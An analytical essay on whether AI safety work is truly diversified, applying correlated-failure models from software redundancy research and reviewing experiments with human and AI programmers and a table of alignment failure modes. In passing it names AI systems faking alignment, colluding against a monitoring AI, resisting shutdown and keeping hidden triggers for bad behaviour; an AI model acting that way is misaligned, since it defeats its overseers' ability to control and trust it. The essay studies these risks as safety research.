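# Shared assumptions behind AI safety portfolios, and whether the field is really diversified

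## AI safety as a portfolio, and what each line of work takes for granted

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of the concern is about highly capable general-purpose systems, the successors of today's chatbots and software agents. Researchers call it misuse when a person uses such a system to cause harm, for instance by attacking a power grid, and misalignment when the system itself acts against its developer's intentions.

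No single method reliably keeps AI systems safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that people can still talk language models out of their safety training, despite massive efforts to stop this, and that several standard training methods together can fail to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The field therefore pursues several lines of work, each a different kind of effort to reduce AI risk. A portfolio is all the lines that a field, funder or company pursues at once, with the share of effort each gets. Those who fund or plan this work often defend the mix roughly as an investor would, on the grounds that if some lines fail, others may succeed. But spreading investments protects an investor only if the holdings don't all depend on the same thing, such as one bank, and an AI safety portfolio may have the same weakness if its lines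 of work share an assumption.

### The main lines of work

Evaluations are tests of what an AI system can do and how it behaves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's technical safety plan, describes the typical use. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks.) Testers build a set of tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability and fix a score at which misuse becomes possible. Only models that reach that score need safeguards, which a "red team" of friendly attackers then tries to get past.

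Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. Training adjusts a huge quantity of numbers in a neural network, but nobody writes down how the network arrives at an answer, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. They hope to catch a misaligned system that passes its tests by appearing aligned. Shah and colleagues judged in 2025 that the research was not yet mature enough to do this.

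Alignment training shapes behaviour directly. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Some developers have an AI judge the outputs against written principles. For questions too hard for a person to judge directly, researchers have proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judge only has to pick the winner.

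Company safety frameworks tie test results to consequences. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at a "Critical" threshold it also requires safeguards during development. This approach dates from at least 2023, when the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set thresholds in advance, commit to specific measures at each, and be ready to pause if the measures were not in place. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack, and said that new safeguards were guiding the pace of development.

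National regulation turns some of these practices into duties. This matters because, as Shah and colleagues point out, if one developer protects its models and the others don't, an attacker can switch to a less secure one. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

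International agreements extend the same reasoning across borders, since a law in one country does not bind a developer in another. Much of this is still aspirational. At one global summit, 16 leading AI companies signed safety commitments, but these are voluntary. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, OpenAI asks governments to encourage international collaboration so that safety keeps pace with capabilities, but this is a policy position and far from a treaty.

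### The case for spreading effort

Victoria Krakovna, later a core contributor to Google DeepMind's plan, made an early, clear argument for variety in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017). She considered safety research speculative because nobody knew the design, algorithms or objectives of the future systems it was supposed to make safe. She therefore argued that different teams should work under different assumptions. Some of the work would turn out useless, but a spread made it more likely "that at least some of us will be right."

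She listed several assumptions on which researchers differed, and gave the most space to how similar future AI will be to current AI. If the two are similar, their safety problems will be too. For example, a system that learns by trial and reward and cheats on its reward today will find cleverer ways to cheat later. That favours experiments on current models. If they are not very similar, there is more reason to derive safety properties from first principles or to look for other designs. She roughly estimated that researchers in industry leaned towards similarity, and that those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work, leaned away from it.

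Her other dimensions concerned which approaches look promising:

- Level of abstraction. One can write down a concrete rule about something people obviously want, such as breathable air, or use a more abstract method for contested notions such as fairness.
- Direct definition or learning from data. One paper tried to define an AI's impact on the world by breaking the world into about 20 billion variables. Another taught a system to do a backflip, which is hard to specify, from human feedback.
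- Modularity. A general AI might be one unified agent, or many separate parts, some of which limit and check the others.

She used the list to point out that few people were working on modular designs or less popular algorithms, or assuming that future systems would be only moderately like current ones. She also used it to judge research by an unusual standard, that an avenue is worth having if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions, even if most people expect it to fail. She defended MIRI's controversial research on this ground, because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions.

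These dimensions cover how AI systems work and how to make them safe, but not how fast AI will improve, whether dangers will be visible in advance, or whether governments can respond. That is a fair limit for a short post on technical research. However, a funder could support work across Krakovna's whole space and every project could still depend on the same assumption, such as there being enough time.

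The more recent argument for variety comes from safety engineering, where defence in depth means having several protections, arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai contrast this with an older picture in which researchers looked for a single, extremely dependable solution to the alignment problem. The usual illustration of defence in depth is James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each protection is a slice and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident gets through only where the holes line up. Nuclear power is the standard example. Operators want the plant to run reliably, but they also want surveillance that catches faults and an emergency plan in case everything else fails.

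OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both adopted defence in depth by name. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists it as one of five core principles, and describes stacking safety training, monitoring after release and information security so that all would have to fail before an incident. OpenAI borrows the approach from aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving cars. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies the principle to the whole life of a model, from sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, through alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, to protections against misuse after release. Google DeepMind has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, and restrict and monitor what it can do.

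These two arguments for variety are easy to confuse. Krakovna's portfolio is a set of bets on different futures, and most of the bets may lose. Defence in depth puts several protections around one system in the future that actually happens. Dung and Mai describe something in between, keeping a method in reserve. For example, if AI systems began to resist shutdown, developers could use a training method they had ready to make resistance less likely. In each version, variety helps only to the extent that the parts fail for different reasons.

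### Topics, teams, methods and assumptions

A funder can diversify a portfolio by topic, team, method or assumption. People tend to count the first three, because they are visible in a budget, and hope that the assumptions will vary too, but often they don't.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The policies differ in some ways; those of xAI and Magic, for instance, rely more on numerical benchmarks than most. But a threshold is useful only if someone's tests detect a dangerous ability before it causes harm. All nine policies depend on this, so on this point they provide little diversification.

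Work on different topics can still rest on the same assumptions. Evaluations, company frameworks and national regulation involve different experts and institutions, but a framework's safeguards depend on evaluation results, and OpenAI meets its legal duties partly through a public document that applies its existing framework. If an evaluation misses a dangerous ability, the framework's safeguards stay off, and the regulator is likely to read a reassuring report.

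Approaches within a single topic can also rest on different assumptions. Krakovna's example was teaching an AI human values. A designer might give the AI a direct rule to keep the air breathable and also teach it a general concept of harm that covers air pollution. The overlap is useful because the rule and the learned concept fail in different circumstances.

### How to tell whether an assumption is load-bearing

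Military planners had a method for identifying what their plans took for granted long before AI companies needed one. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND report for the US Army, defines an assumption as a claim about the future on which an organisation's current plans or operations rest. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the claim is true. Some officers would have called it a fact that the Russian army was the main threat to the United States, and others a judgment, but a plan could rest on it either way.

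Their test is to suppose an assumption false and ask whether the plan would have to change significantly. If it would, the assumption is important. They tried this on a draft of future Army doctrine, which assumed that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. If the Army fought a war alone, the doctrine would not have to change, so the assumption is not important by this test, even though the Army had spent a great deal of money and energy preparing to fight with allies. The draft also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective. If they weren't, the doctrine would be in serious trouble. The test therefore identifies what a plan depends on, which can be quite different from what its owners care about.

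In the later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar replaced "important" with "load-bearing", which is the better word. With a slight adjustment for AI safety, a load-bearing assumption is a condition that, if false, would remove most of the value of a line of work. A shared assumption is one that is load-bearing for several lines of work.

Dung and Mai supply the conditions for two of the six lines above, alignment training and interpretability. Feedback training needs raters who recognise good performance, and some interpretability methods need safety-relevant behaviour to correspond to stable patterns inside the model. The other conditions follow from how each line works, and every entry in the right-hand column is a judgment.

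| Line of work | A condition it needs | What is left if the condition is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations | Testers can draw out a model's real abilities before outsiders do | Test tasks that can be improved; the verdict "too weak to do harm" is worthless |
| Interpretability | Dangerous behaviour corresponds to stable patterns inside the model | Some general science of neural networks |
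| Alignment training | Raters, human or AI, can tell good output from bad | A model that follows instructions better and may be no safer |
| Company frameworks | Danger shows up in tests while there is still time to add safeguards | A public promise to which outsiders can hold the company |
| National regulation | A government can learn of a danger and enforce its rules | Published documents, of some use to journalists and courts |
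| International agreements | States keep their word and can check on one another | Contacts between officials and scientists |

Evaluations and frameworks depend on nearly the same conditions, and regulation and international agreements both need functioning states. This suggests three possible shared assumptions: that AI capability does not jump far ahead of what people have tested and prepared for, that danger gives signs which people recognise in time, and that governments can act on those signs.

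The right-hand column always has something in it, which makes the test awkward to apply. One hard case is in Google DeepMind's plan, where Shah and colleagues assume that the most capable AI will keep coming from the current paradigm, by which they mean more computing power and data, learning and search, and better algorithms. They then describe two ways this could be false.

In one scenario, progress within the paradigm stalls before AI becomes capable of severe harm, and much of Shah and colleagues' research loses its relevance. The assumption is clearly important by RAND's criterion, because the plan would change a lot if it were false. But Shah and colleagues say their approach would fail "relatively gracefully" in this case, since most of the danger it was meant for would also be gone. Applying the criterion to safety work therefore also requires estimating how much danger would remain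 if the assumption were false.

In the other case, a new paradigm replaces the current one and AI goes on improving. The danger remains, and Shah and colleagues concede that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate. The damage would probably be uneven. Interpretability tools that read the internal activity of today's neural networks would lose most of their value. Access controls and logging would lose little, because they limit or record what a program can touch, whatever method produced it. Evaluations would fall in between, because testers could still score a system's output but might not know which tasks to set. Part of regulation is also exposed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, depends on legal compute thresholds, which are the amounts of computation used in law to decide which models are covered. If a new method reached the same abilities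 with far less computation, a dangerous model could fall outside the rules.

The current paradigm is therefore load-bearing for interpretability and arguably for regulation that relies on compute thresholds, but not for access control. Each assumption has to be judged separately for each line of work, so it isn't useful to ask whether the portfolio as a whole "depends on the paradigm". There is also no formula for how much lost value counts as "most". Dewar and colleagues, who met the same difficulty, advise raising the bar for how large a change counts if the list of important assumptions becomes unmanageable, but only as a last resort, because dropping an assumption that matters is worse than keeping one that doesn't.

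### Stated and hidden assumptions

The test works only on assumptions that somebody has noticed. Dewar and colleagues distinguish explicit assumptions, which planners choose or receive as orders, from implicit ones. Some implicit assumptions go unrecognised, while others are known but left unsaid, such as the assumption in an Army document that there would still be a separate Army 15 years later. In the draft doctrine they found 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. When they went back over the examples they had chosen to publish, arguably only the implicit ones were important. The evidence is one document and a handful of examples, but the pattern makes sense because planners have usually already thought about the assumptions they write down. Dewar adds that an organisation whose plan works forgets the assumptions behind it, which become part of its habits and are then hard to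 question.

AI alignment has its own version of the problem. Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay of 2022 from an alignment research company, lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers normally make without thinking:

- there is some limit on the forces they have to deal with;
- they can study the thing itself;
- they can try, fail and try again;
- the future will behave much as the present suggests;
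- they can study a system apart from its surroundings;
- a system responds to a push in a straightforward way.

Conjecture expects all six assumptions to fail for very powerful AI, and thinks that the failure of some would cause others to fail. For instance, if nobody can limit how bad a failed first attempt would be, then nobody can safely learn by trial and error. Many researchers would dispute that. Shah and colleagues expect to test and correct their approach step by step as capabilities grow. But Conjecture's main complaint is that people let such assumptions steer their work without ever debating them.

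Google DeepMind's plan is the best public example of a safety portfolio that states its assumptions. Shah and colleagues set out five core assumptions, with the evidence for each and its consequences for their research. They assume that the current paradigm will continue and that AI will keep improving after it reaches human level. They also assume that nobody can say when highly capable AI will arrive, though they consider 2030 plausible. The last two assumptions are that AI that automates research could speed up progress, and that capabilities will not make large sudden jumps, provided that the computing power and research effort going into them grow fairly smoothly.

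Of these five assumptions, the plan depends only on the current paradigm continuing and on there being no sudden jumps. The other three are precautions. If AI did stop at human level, the plan would be more cautious than necessary but would still work. If progress never accelerated, safety researchers would have more time. Uncertainty about timing is a reason to prefer measures that developers can apply at short notice, and if the timing were certain, that preference would at worst be wasteful. A published list of assumptions can therefore mix precautions with claims the plan depends on, and it takes some work to tell them apart.

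The list is also incomplete by the paper's own account. Elsewhere, Shah and colleagues say that their approach to misuse relies on dangerous capabilities arising in leading models from centralised development. If such capabilities came instead from combining several easily reproduced components, an attacker could rebuild one of them without its safeguards. This assumption looks load-bearing for the whole effort to block access. Dewar advises planners to publish their list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", because a newcomer will often spot the missing one.

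Stating assumptions also helps red teams test them and lets critics disagree precisely. Google DeepMind's plan includes stress tests, in which a red team tries to show that some assumption in an alignment plan is false, so the team needs to know what the plan assumes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objected strongly to several of the key assumptions in OpenAI's safety document but still called the document strong, given those assumptions.

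Outsiders can compare one organisation's assumptions with another's. OpenAI writes that it used to think of AGI as a sudden moment, and that it initially held back its GPT-2 language model for that reason. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems, so it has adopted nearly the opposite policy of releasing models step by step to learn how to make the next one safe. Its release policy depends on its view of how AI progresses. Google DeepMind, a competitor with its own staff and research programme, bases its plan on much the same view of gradual progress.

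## How a shared assumption makes separate efforts fail together

If AI progress turns out not to be gradual, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will both have planned on a false assumption. Dung and Mai use simple arithmetic to show how much this kind of overlap can increase risk. Suppose that ten safety methods each fail one time in ten, and that harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of harm is 0.1^10, or one in 10 billion. If the methods always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with one method. In that case, a single method that failed one time in a hundred would be safer than all ten.

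Multiplying the failure probabilities of several methods is valid only when the failures are independent, meaning that one method's failure doesn't change the probability that the others will fail. Failures are dependent when they occur together more often than they would by chance. Real sets of safety methods probably lie between Dung and Mai's extremes, and the best theory of these intermediate cases comes from software engineering.

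### Why programs written separately fail together

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers wanted software reliable enough to control an aircraft. One proposal was N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Supporters tended to assume that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately written versions can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody.

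Their argument starts with the whole population of programmers who might write the program. For any input x, θ(x) (theta) is the proportion of them whose program would get x wrong. Two random teams work separately, so the chance that both get x wrong is θ(x) × θ(x). Nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. By a standard identity,

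P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average of θ, which is also the chance that a single program fails. Var(θ) is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Multiplying two programs' failure chances gives only E[θ]². Variance is never negative, so joint failures are at least as common as that product, and the two figures are equal only if every input is equally hard.

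Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each comes up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin shows tails half the time overall, but both show tails together 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. Tails on one coin is slight evidence that the 60% condition applies, which makes tails on the other a little more likely.

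The gap can be far larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, gives an example with five possible inputs. Every program handles the most common input correctly, and that input arrives 99% of the time. Each of the four rare inputs makes between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A program fails on average 0.58% of the time, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time. They actually do so 0.37% of the time, over a hundred times as often.

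Even highly reliable programs may not fail independently, because their rare failures can fall on the same inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, five versions of a program would bring the chance of system failure below one in a billion if they failed independently, but it takes 17 if inputs vary modestly in difficulty. If most programmers would get certain inputs wrong, a majority vote can't bring the failure rate below the frequency of those inputs, no matter how many versions vote.

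The same algebra applies to safety work if we read "input" as "the way the world turns out". A few possible worlds are hard for nearly every line of work, such as one where AI capability increases greatly over a few weeks.

### A worked example

Suppose that harm occurs only if four separate efforts all fail. All four depend on the same assumption, which has a 0.8 probability of being true. Each effort fails with probability 0.2 if the assumption is true and 0.9 if it is false, and the failures are otherwise independent. These numbers are invented, but not extreme.

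Overall, each effort fails with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. Someone who knew only this figure and took the failures to be independent would put the chance that all four fail at 0.34⁴, or 0.013. The correct calculation treats the two worlds separately:

0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 0.2 × 0.9⁴ = 0.0013 + 0.1312 ≈ 0.13

The risk is ten times higher than it looked when the efforts were treated as independent, and 99% of it comes from the case where the shared assumption is false. It would take 26 efforts of this kind to provide the safety that four seemed to provide.

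A fifth similar effort therefore helps very little, lowering the chance of joint failure from 0.13 to 0.118. To do better, a planner needs an effort that fails in different circumstances. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to cover this. If one team uses method A and another uses method B, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and

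P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The variance has become a covariance, which measures whether cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens when A tends to do well where B does badly and vice versa. The pair then fails together less often than if the two were independent.

For example, suppose the fifth effort doesn't depend on the assumption and fails 50% of the time. It is worse on its own than any of the other four, which each fail 34% of the time, but adding it halves the risk that all the efforts fail, to 6.6%. Another candidate fails 70% of the time if the assumption holds and 30% if it is false. It fails 62% of the time overall, but adding it instead lowers the risk that all the efforts fail to 4.0%.

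| Portfolio | All fail if the assumption holds | All fail if it is false | Overall chance that all fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four similar efforts | 0.0016 | 0.656 | 0.13 |
| Five similar efforts | 0.0003 | 0.590 | 0.118 |
| Ten similar efforts | 0.0000001 | 0.349 | 0.070 |
| Four similar, plus one that fails half the time in either case | 0.0008 | 0.328 | 0.066 |
| Four similar, plus one that does better if the assumption is false | 0.0011 | 0.197 | 0.040 |

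Adding six more efforts of the usual kind reduces the joint risk slightly less than adding one that has a 50% chance of working in either world. Improving the existing four also helps more in the unexpected world. Cutting their failure rate in the expected world from 20% to 10% would leave the joint risk at 0.13, while cutting it in the unexpected world from 90% to 80% would lower the joint risk to 0.083.

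Littlewood and colleagues make the same point with the example of a manager choosing two methods for a system with one backup. Two mediocre methods that differ a lot can beat the two best. They also warn that difference isn't enough. If method B is much less reliable than method A, it may still fail where A is weak, and the manager would do better to use A twice. In the worked example, a fifth effort that failed 95% of the time in either world would lower the joint risk only to 0.126, so a poor enough hedge helps less than another effort of the existing kind.

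Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. The size of a positive one is also hard to establish, because estimating how difficulty varies requires many separately written programs and many inputs. Butler and Finelli, writing for NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. Someone planning AI safety work has even less evidence, because there is only one trial, so any probabilities in the formula are guesses. In the example, the joint risk depends almost entirely on two of these guesses: how likely the assumption is to be false, and how badly each effort does if it is.

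The covariance can be measured when there are many cases to test. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the formula to an AI that writes software and another that checks it. A flaw escapes when the writer makes it and the checker misses it, and two models with overlapping training data may well find the same things hard. Ghanem proposes dividing the actual escape rate by the rate expected if the two models failed independently. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means the checker is worse at catching the writer's flaws than other people's. The same sort of ratio is about 1.7 for two efforts from the worked example and about 10 for all four, because each extra effort multiplies the error from assuming independence.

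### Why an investor's measure is not enough

Investors have a standard way of discounting holdings that move together. Suppose n holdings have equally variable returns and each pair has a correlation of ρ (rho), where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average return then varies as much as it would with a smaller number of unrelated holdings:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The failures of any two of the four efforts in the example have a correlation of about 0.35, which is their covariance, 0.078, divided by the variance of a single failure, 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.224. The effective number of independent efforts is then 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.35), or about 2. Adding more similar efforts can never raise this number above 1/0.35, a little under 3.

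This is a useful warning, since four budget lines count as only about two. But the formula measures variance, and preventing a catastrophe depends mostly on the chance that every effort fails. An investor's result is the sum of all the returns, so a gain on one holding makes up for a loss on another. That portfolio is safer if the total swings less. With backups against a single disaster, one success is enough, and two portfolios with the same effective number can differ a lot in how likely they are to fail completely.

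For instance, suppose that the shared assumption has a 50% chance of being false, and that each effort fails 6% of the time if it holds and 62% if it doesn't. Each effort still fails 34% of the time overall, with a correlation of 0.35 and an effective number of about 2, but the chance that all four fail is 7.4% instead of 13%. The original portfolio is more dangerous because its shared assumption is less likely to be false, but each effort is more likely to fail when it is. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together.

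Variance is still worth tracking when harm comes in many small pieces. A company defending against thousands of attempted frauds cares about the total number that succeed, so its efforts add up much as investments do.

### Backups and links

The efforts discussed so far have all been backups, each able to prevent harm when the others fail. Littlewood and colleagues' standard case is a plant with two separate protection channels, either of which can order a shutdown. Other efforts are links in a chain that works only if every link works. For example, a test that finds a dangerous ability prevents no harm unless somebody believes the result and has the power to act on it.

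Dependence harms backups but helps chains. Take three links with the same numbers as before, so that each works with probability 0.8 if the assumption holds and 0.1 if it is false, or 0.66 overall. If they were independent, the whole chain would work with probability 0.66³, or 0.29. With the shared assumption it is

0.8 × 0.8³ + 0.2 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.41

A chain breaks if any one link does, so it breaks less often when its links fail at the same time than when they fail at different times. The opposite is true of backups, because harm occurs only when they all fail at once.

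A hedge against a shared assumption is therefore useful only if it can prevent harm without relying on the other links. Suppose a planner replaces one of the three links with a step that works 66% of the time whether or not the assumption holds. The probability that the whole chain works falls from 0.41 to 0.34, even though the new step is as reliable on average as the old one and seems to add diversification. With a step that works half the time, like the coin toss that halved the risk when it was a backup, the probability falls to 0.26.

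Real arrangements usually combine backups and links, with several chains side by side. If two of these three-link chains rest on the same assumption, they both fail with probability 0.39. With the same numbers but a separate assumption for each chain, the probability is 0.35. So it helps for the links within a chain to share an assumption, and for different chains to rest on different ones. Whether a shared assumption is a weakness therefore depends on which efforts are backups and which are links, and for AI safety that is debatable.

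### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The classic evidence on whether separately written programs fail independently comes from an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 and later defended in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working separately from the same short specification, each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before admission, and the tests were different for each program so that the screening wouldn't filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

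Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program was right in about 99% of cases.

To test whether the programs failed independently, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more should fail on the same case by chance. If the rates are p₁ to p₂₇, the probability that no program fails on a given case is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇). The probability of a joint failure is 1 minus this, minus the probability that exactly one program fails. Over a million cases, the expected number of joint failures is 127, according to a recalculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two of the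 cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some programs failed together because their programmers made the same mistake. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact arithmetic but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. Knight and Leveson also found programs that failed on the same cases because of bugs that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the code. Two efforts can therefore fail together without sharing a visible flaw, and comparing their designs may not reveal the risk.

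Voting still helped a great deal. The average three-program system failed on about 40 cases in a million, compared with 700 for the average single program. Given the individual failure rates, the three-program figure would have been roughly one in a million if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues add that some three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average gain is not guaranteed for any particular system.

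Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They mainly argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own study, in which six programs had few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics should have measured whether programs fail on the same cases, rather than counting identical faults. They could find no sign that the other study had tested this.

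The critics also thought that 200 tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests were only a screen for the experiment. The students' programs also failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were reported. Knight and Leveson doubted that more testing would have removed the shared faults, since test writers are likely to overlook the same awkward cases as programmers. A later study of eight programs, co-authored by Leveson, supported this view.

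Critics also objected that the task was small and that the programmers were students. Both objections are fair, though the critics' own experiments had the same limits. The critics' larger task came with a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, leaving programmers less room to differ. On experience, Knight and Leveson could offer only one participant with more than ten years of professional programming, whose program had failures that coincided with those of a student who had none.

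The best reply to the critics was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of them. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and it too rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that multiplying the failure rates was unjustified for this particular problem. They did not say that N-version programming was useless.

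### The same experiment with AI programmers

Students at two universities have a lot in common, and AI models trained on much of the same text may have more. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and correct programs on their own. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Each of the 69 resulting combinations wrote one program, and 48 of the programs passed the 200-test screen.

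On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 cases, when independence would have given about 115. That is 3.7 times the expected number, against about ten times in 1986. The lower ratio is not reliable evidence that the AI programmers were more independent than the students, because the ratio depends heavily on how many programs are pooled. Within a single language, it ranged from 17 for Python to 155 for Pascal. Each language had 419 joint failures, and the number hardly rose when Ron and colleagues pooled all three, whereas the number expected by chance grows with the size of the pool.

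The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions require a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle will cover them, so these programs gave the wrong answer. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Ron and colleagues traced a rarer set of failures to an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle. This is closer to a shared assumption, since every programmer starts from the same document.

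Using an agent system from a different company, often with a different model, made little difference to whether two programs failed together. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%) failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems (55%).

Ron and colleagues still regard their results as good news for N-version programming. They took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst group still failed on 419 cases,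 the same as the number of joint failures within each language, because voting removed the individual mistakes but not the shared one.

These results come from one problem, with one program from each combination, so the exact figures would change on another run. A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. It defines redundancy effectiveness as the gain from majority voting divided by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Ghanem reports that a vote among five programs achieved less than half of the expected gain. The choice of models to combine mattered far more than the programming language or the prompting method.

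Better models may not fix this. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. They argue that this weakens the case for using one AI model to oversee another.

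## Failure modes shared by technical alignment methods

Knight and Leveson could run their 27 programs on a million cases and count how often several failed at once. Nobody can do this for methods of aligning highly capable AI, because the systems that matter most don't exist yet. Dung and Mai therefore used argument to assess whether each of seven possible causes of failure would be a problem for each of seven alignment methods. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before.

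### Seven methods and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Some failure modes are specific to one family of methods. Debate, for example, may fail if it is easier to persuade people of falsehoods than of truths. Their comparison covers only general failure modes, which could affect technically dissimilar methods and so defeat several protections at once.

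Three of the methods are the familiar forms of alignment training: human feedback, AI feedback and debate, in which training rewards the winning side. The other four are:

- Weak-to-strong training. A weaker supervisor, such as a person or an older model, trains a stronger model, in the hope that the student will end up better than its teacher.
- Representation engineering. Researchers find the pattern of activity inside a network that goes with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
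- Scientist AI. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system that explains observations and answers questions, with a stated degree of uncertainty, but pursues no goals and takes no actions. It could also screen the actions of other AI systems.
- Iterated amplification. A person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs. Their combined work then trains a stronger AI, and the cycle repeats.

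The failure modes are:

- Safety tax. Making a system safe costs something, usually performance, and developers may be unwilling or unable to pay.
- Capability. AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- Deception. Early in training, systems develop a strong tendency to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion. AI systems work together against a method that relies on one of them to watch or train another.
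- Emergent misalignment. Training a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways.
- Evaluation. Judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- Generalisation. Systems carry their safety training over to new situations in dangerous ways, for instance by behaving well only in circumstances like those they met in training.

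The safety tax is the least obvious of these failure modes, because it can make a perfectly safe proposal useless. AI at its 2010 level could not cause a catastrophe, but a plan to build nothing more capable would fail, because many developers would gain too much by ignoring it.

In the table, "exposed" means Dung and Mai think the condition could defeat the method, and a dash means they don't. An asterisk marks a cell that their own text contradicts.

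| Method | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | – | exposed | exposed | – | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| AI feedback | – | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| Weak-to-strong training | – | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed |
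| Debate | unclear | exposed | – | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| Representation engineering | – | – | exposed | – | – | – | exposed |
| Scientist AI | exposed | unclear* | – | unclear | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | exposed | – | –* | –* | – | – | exposed |

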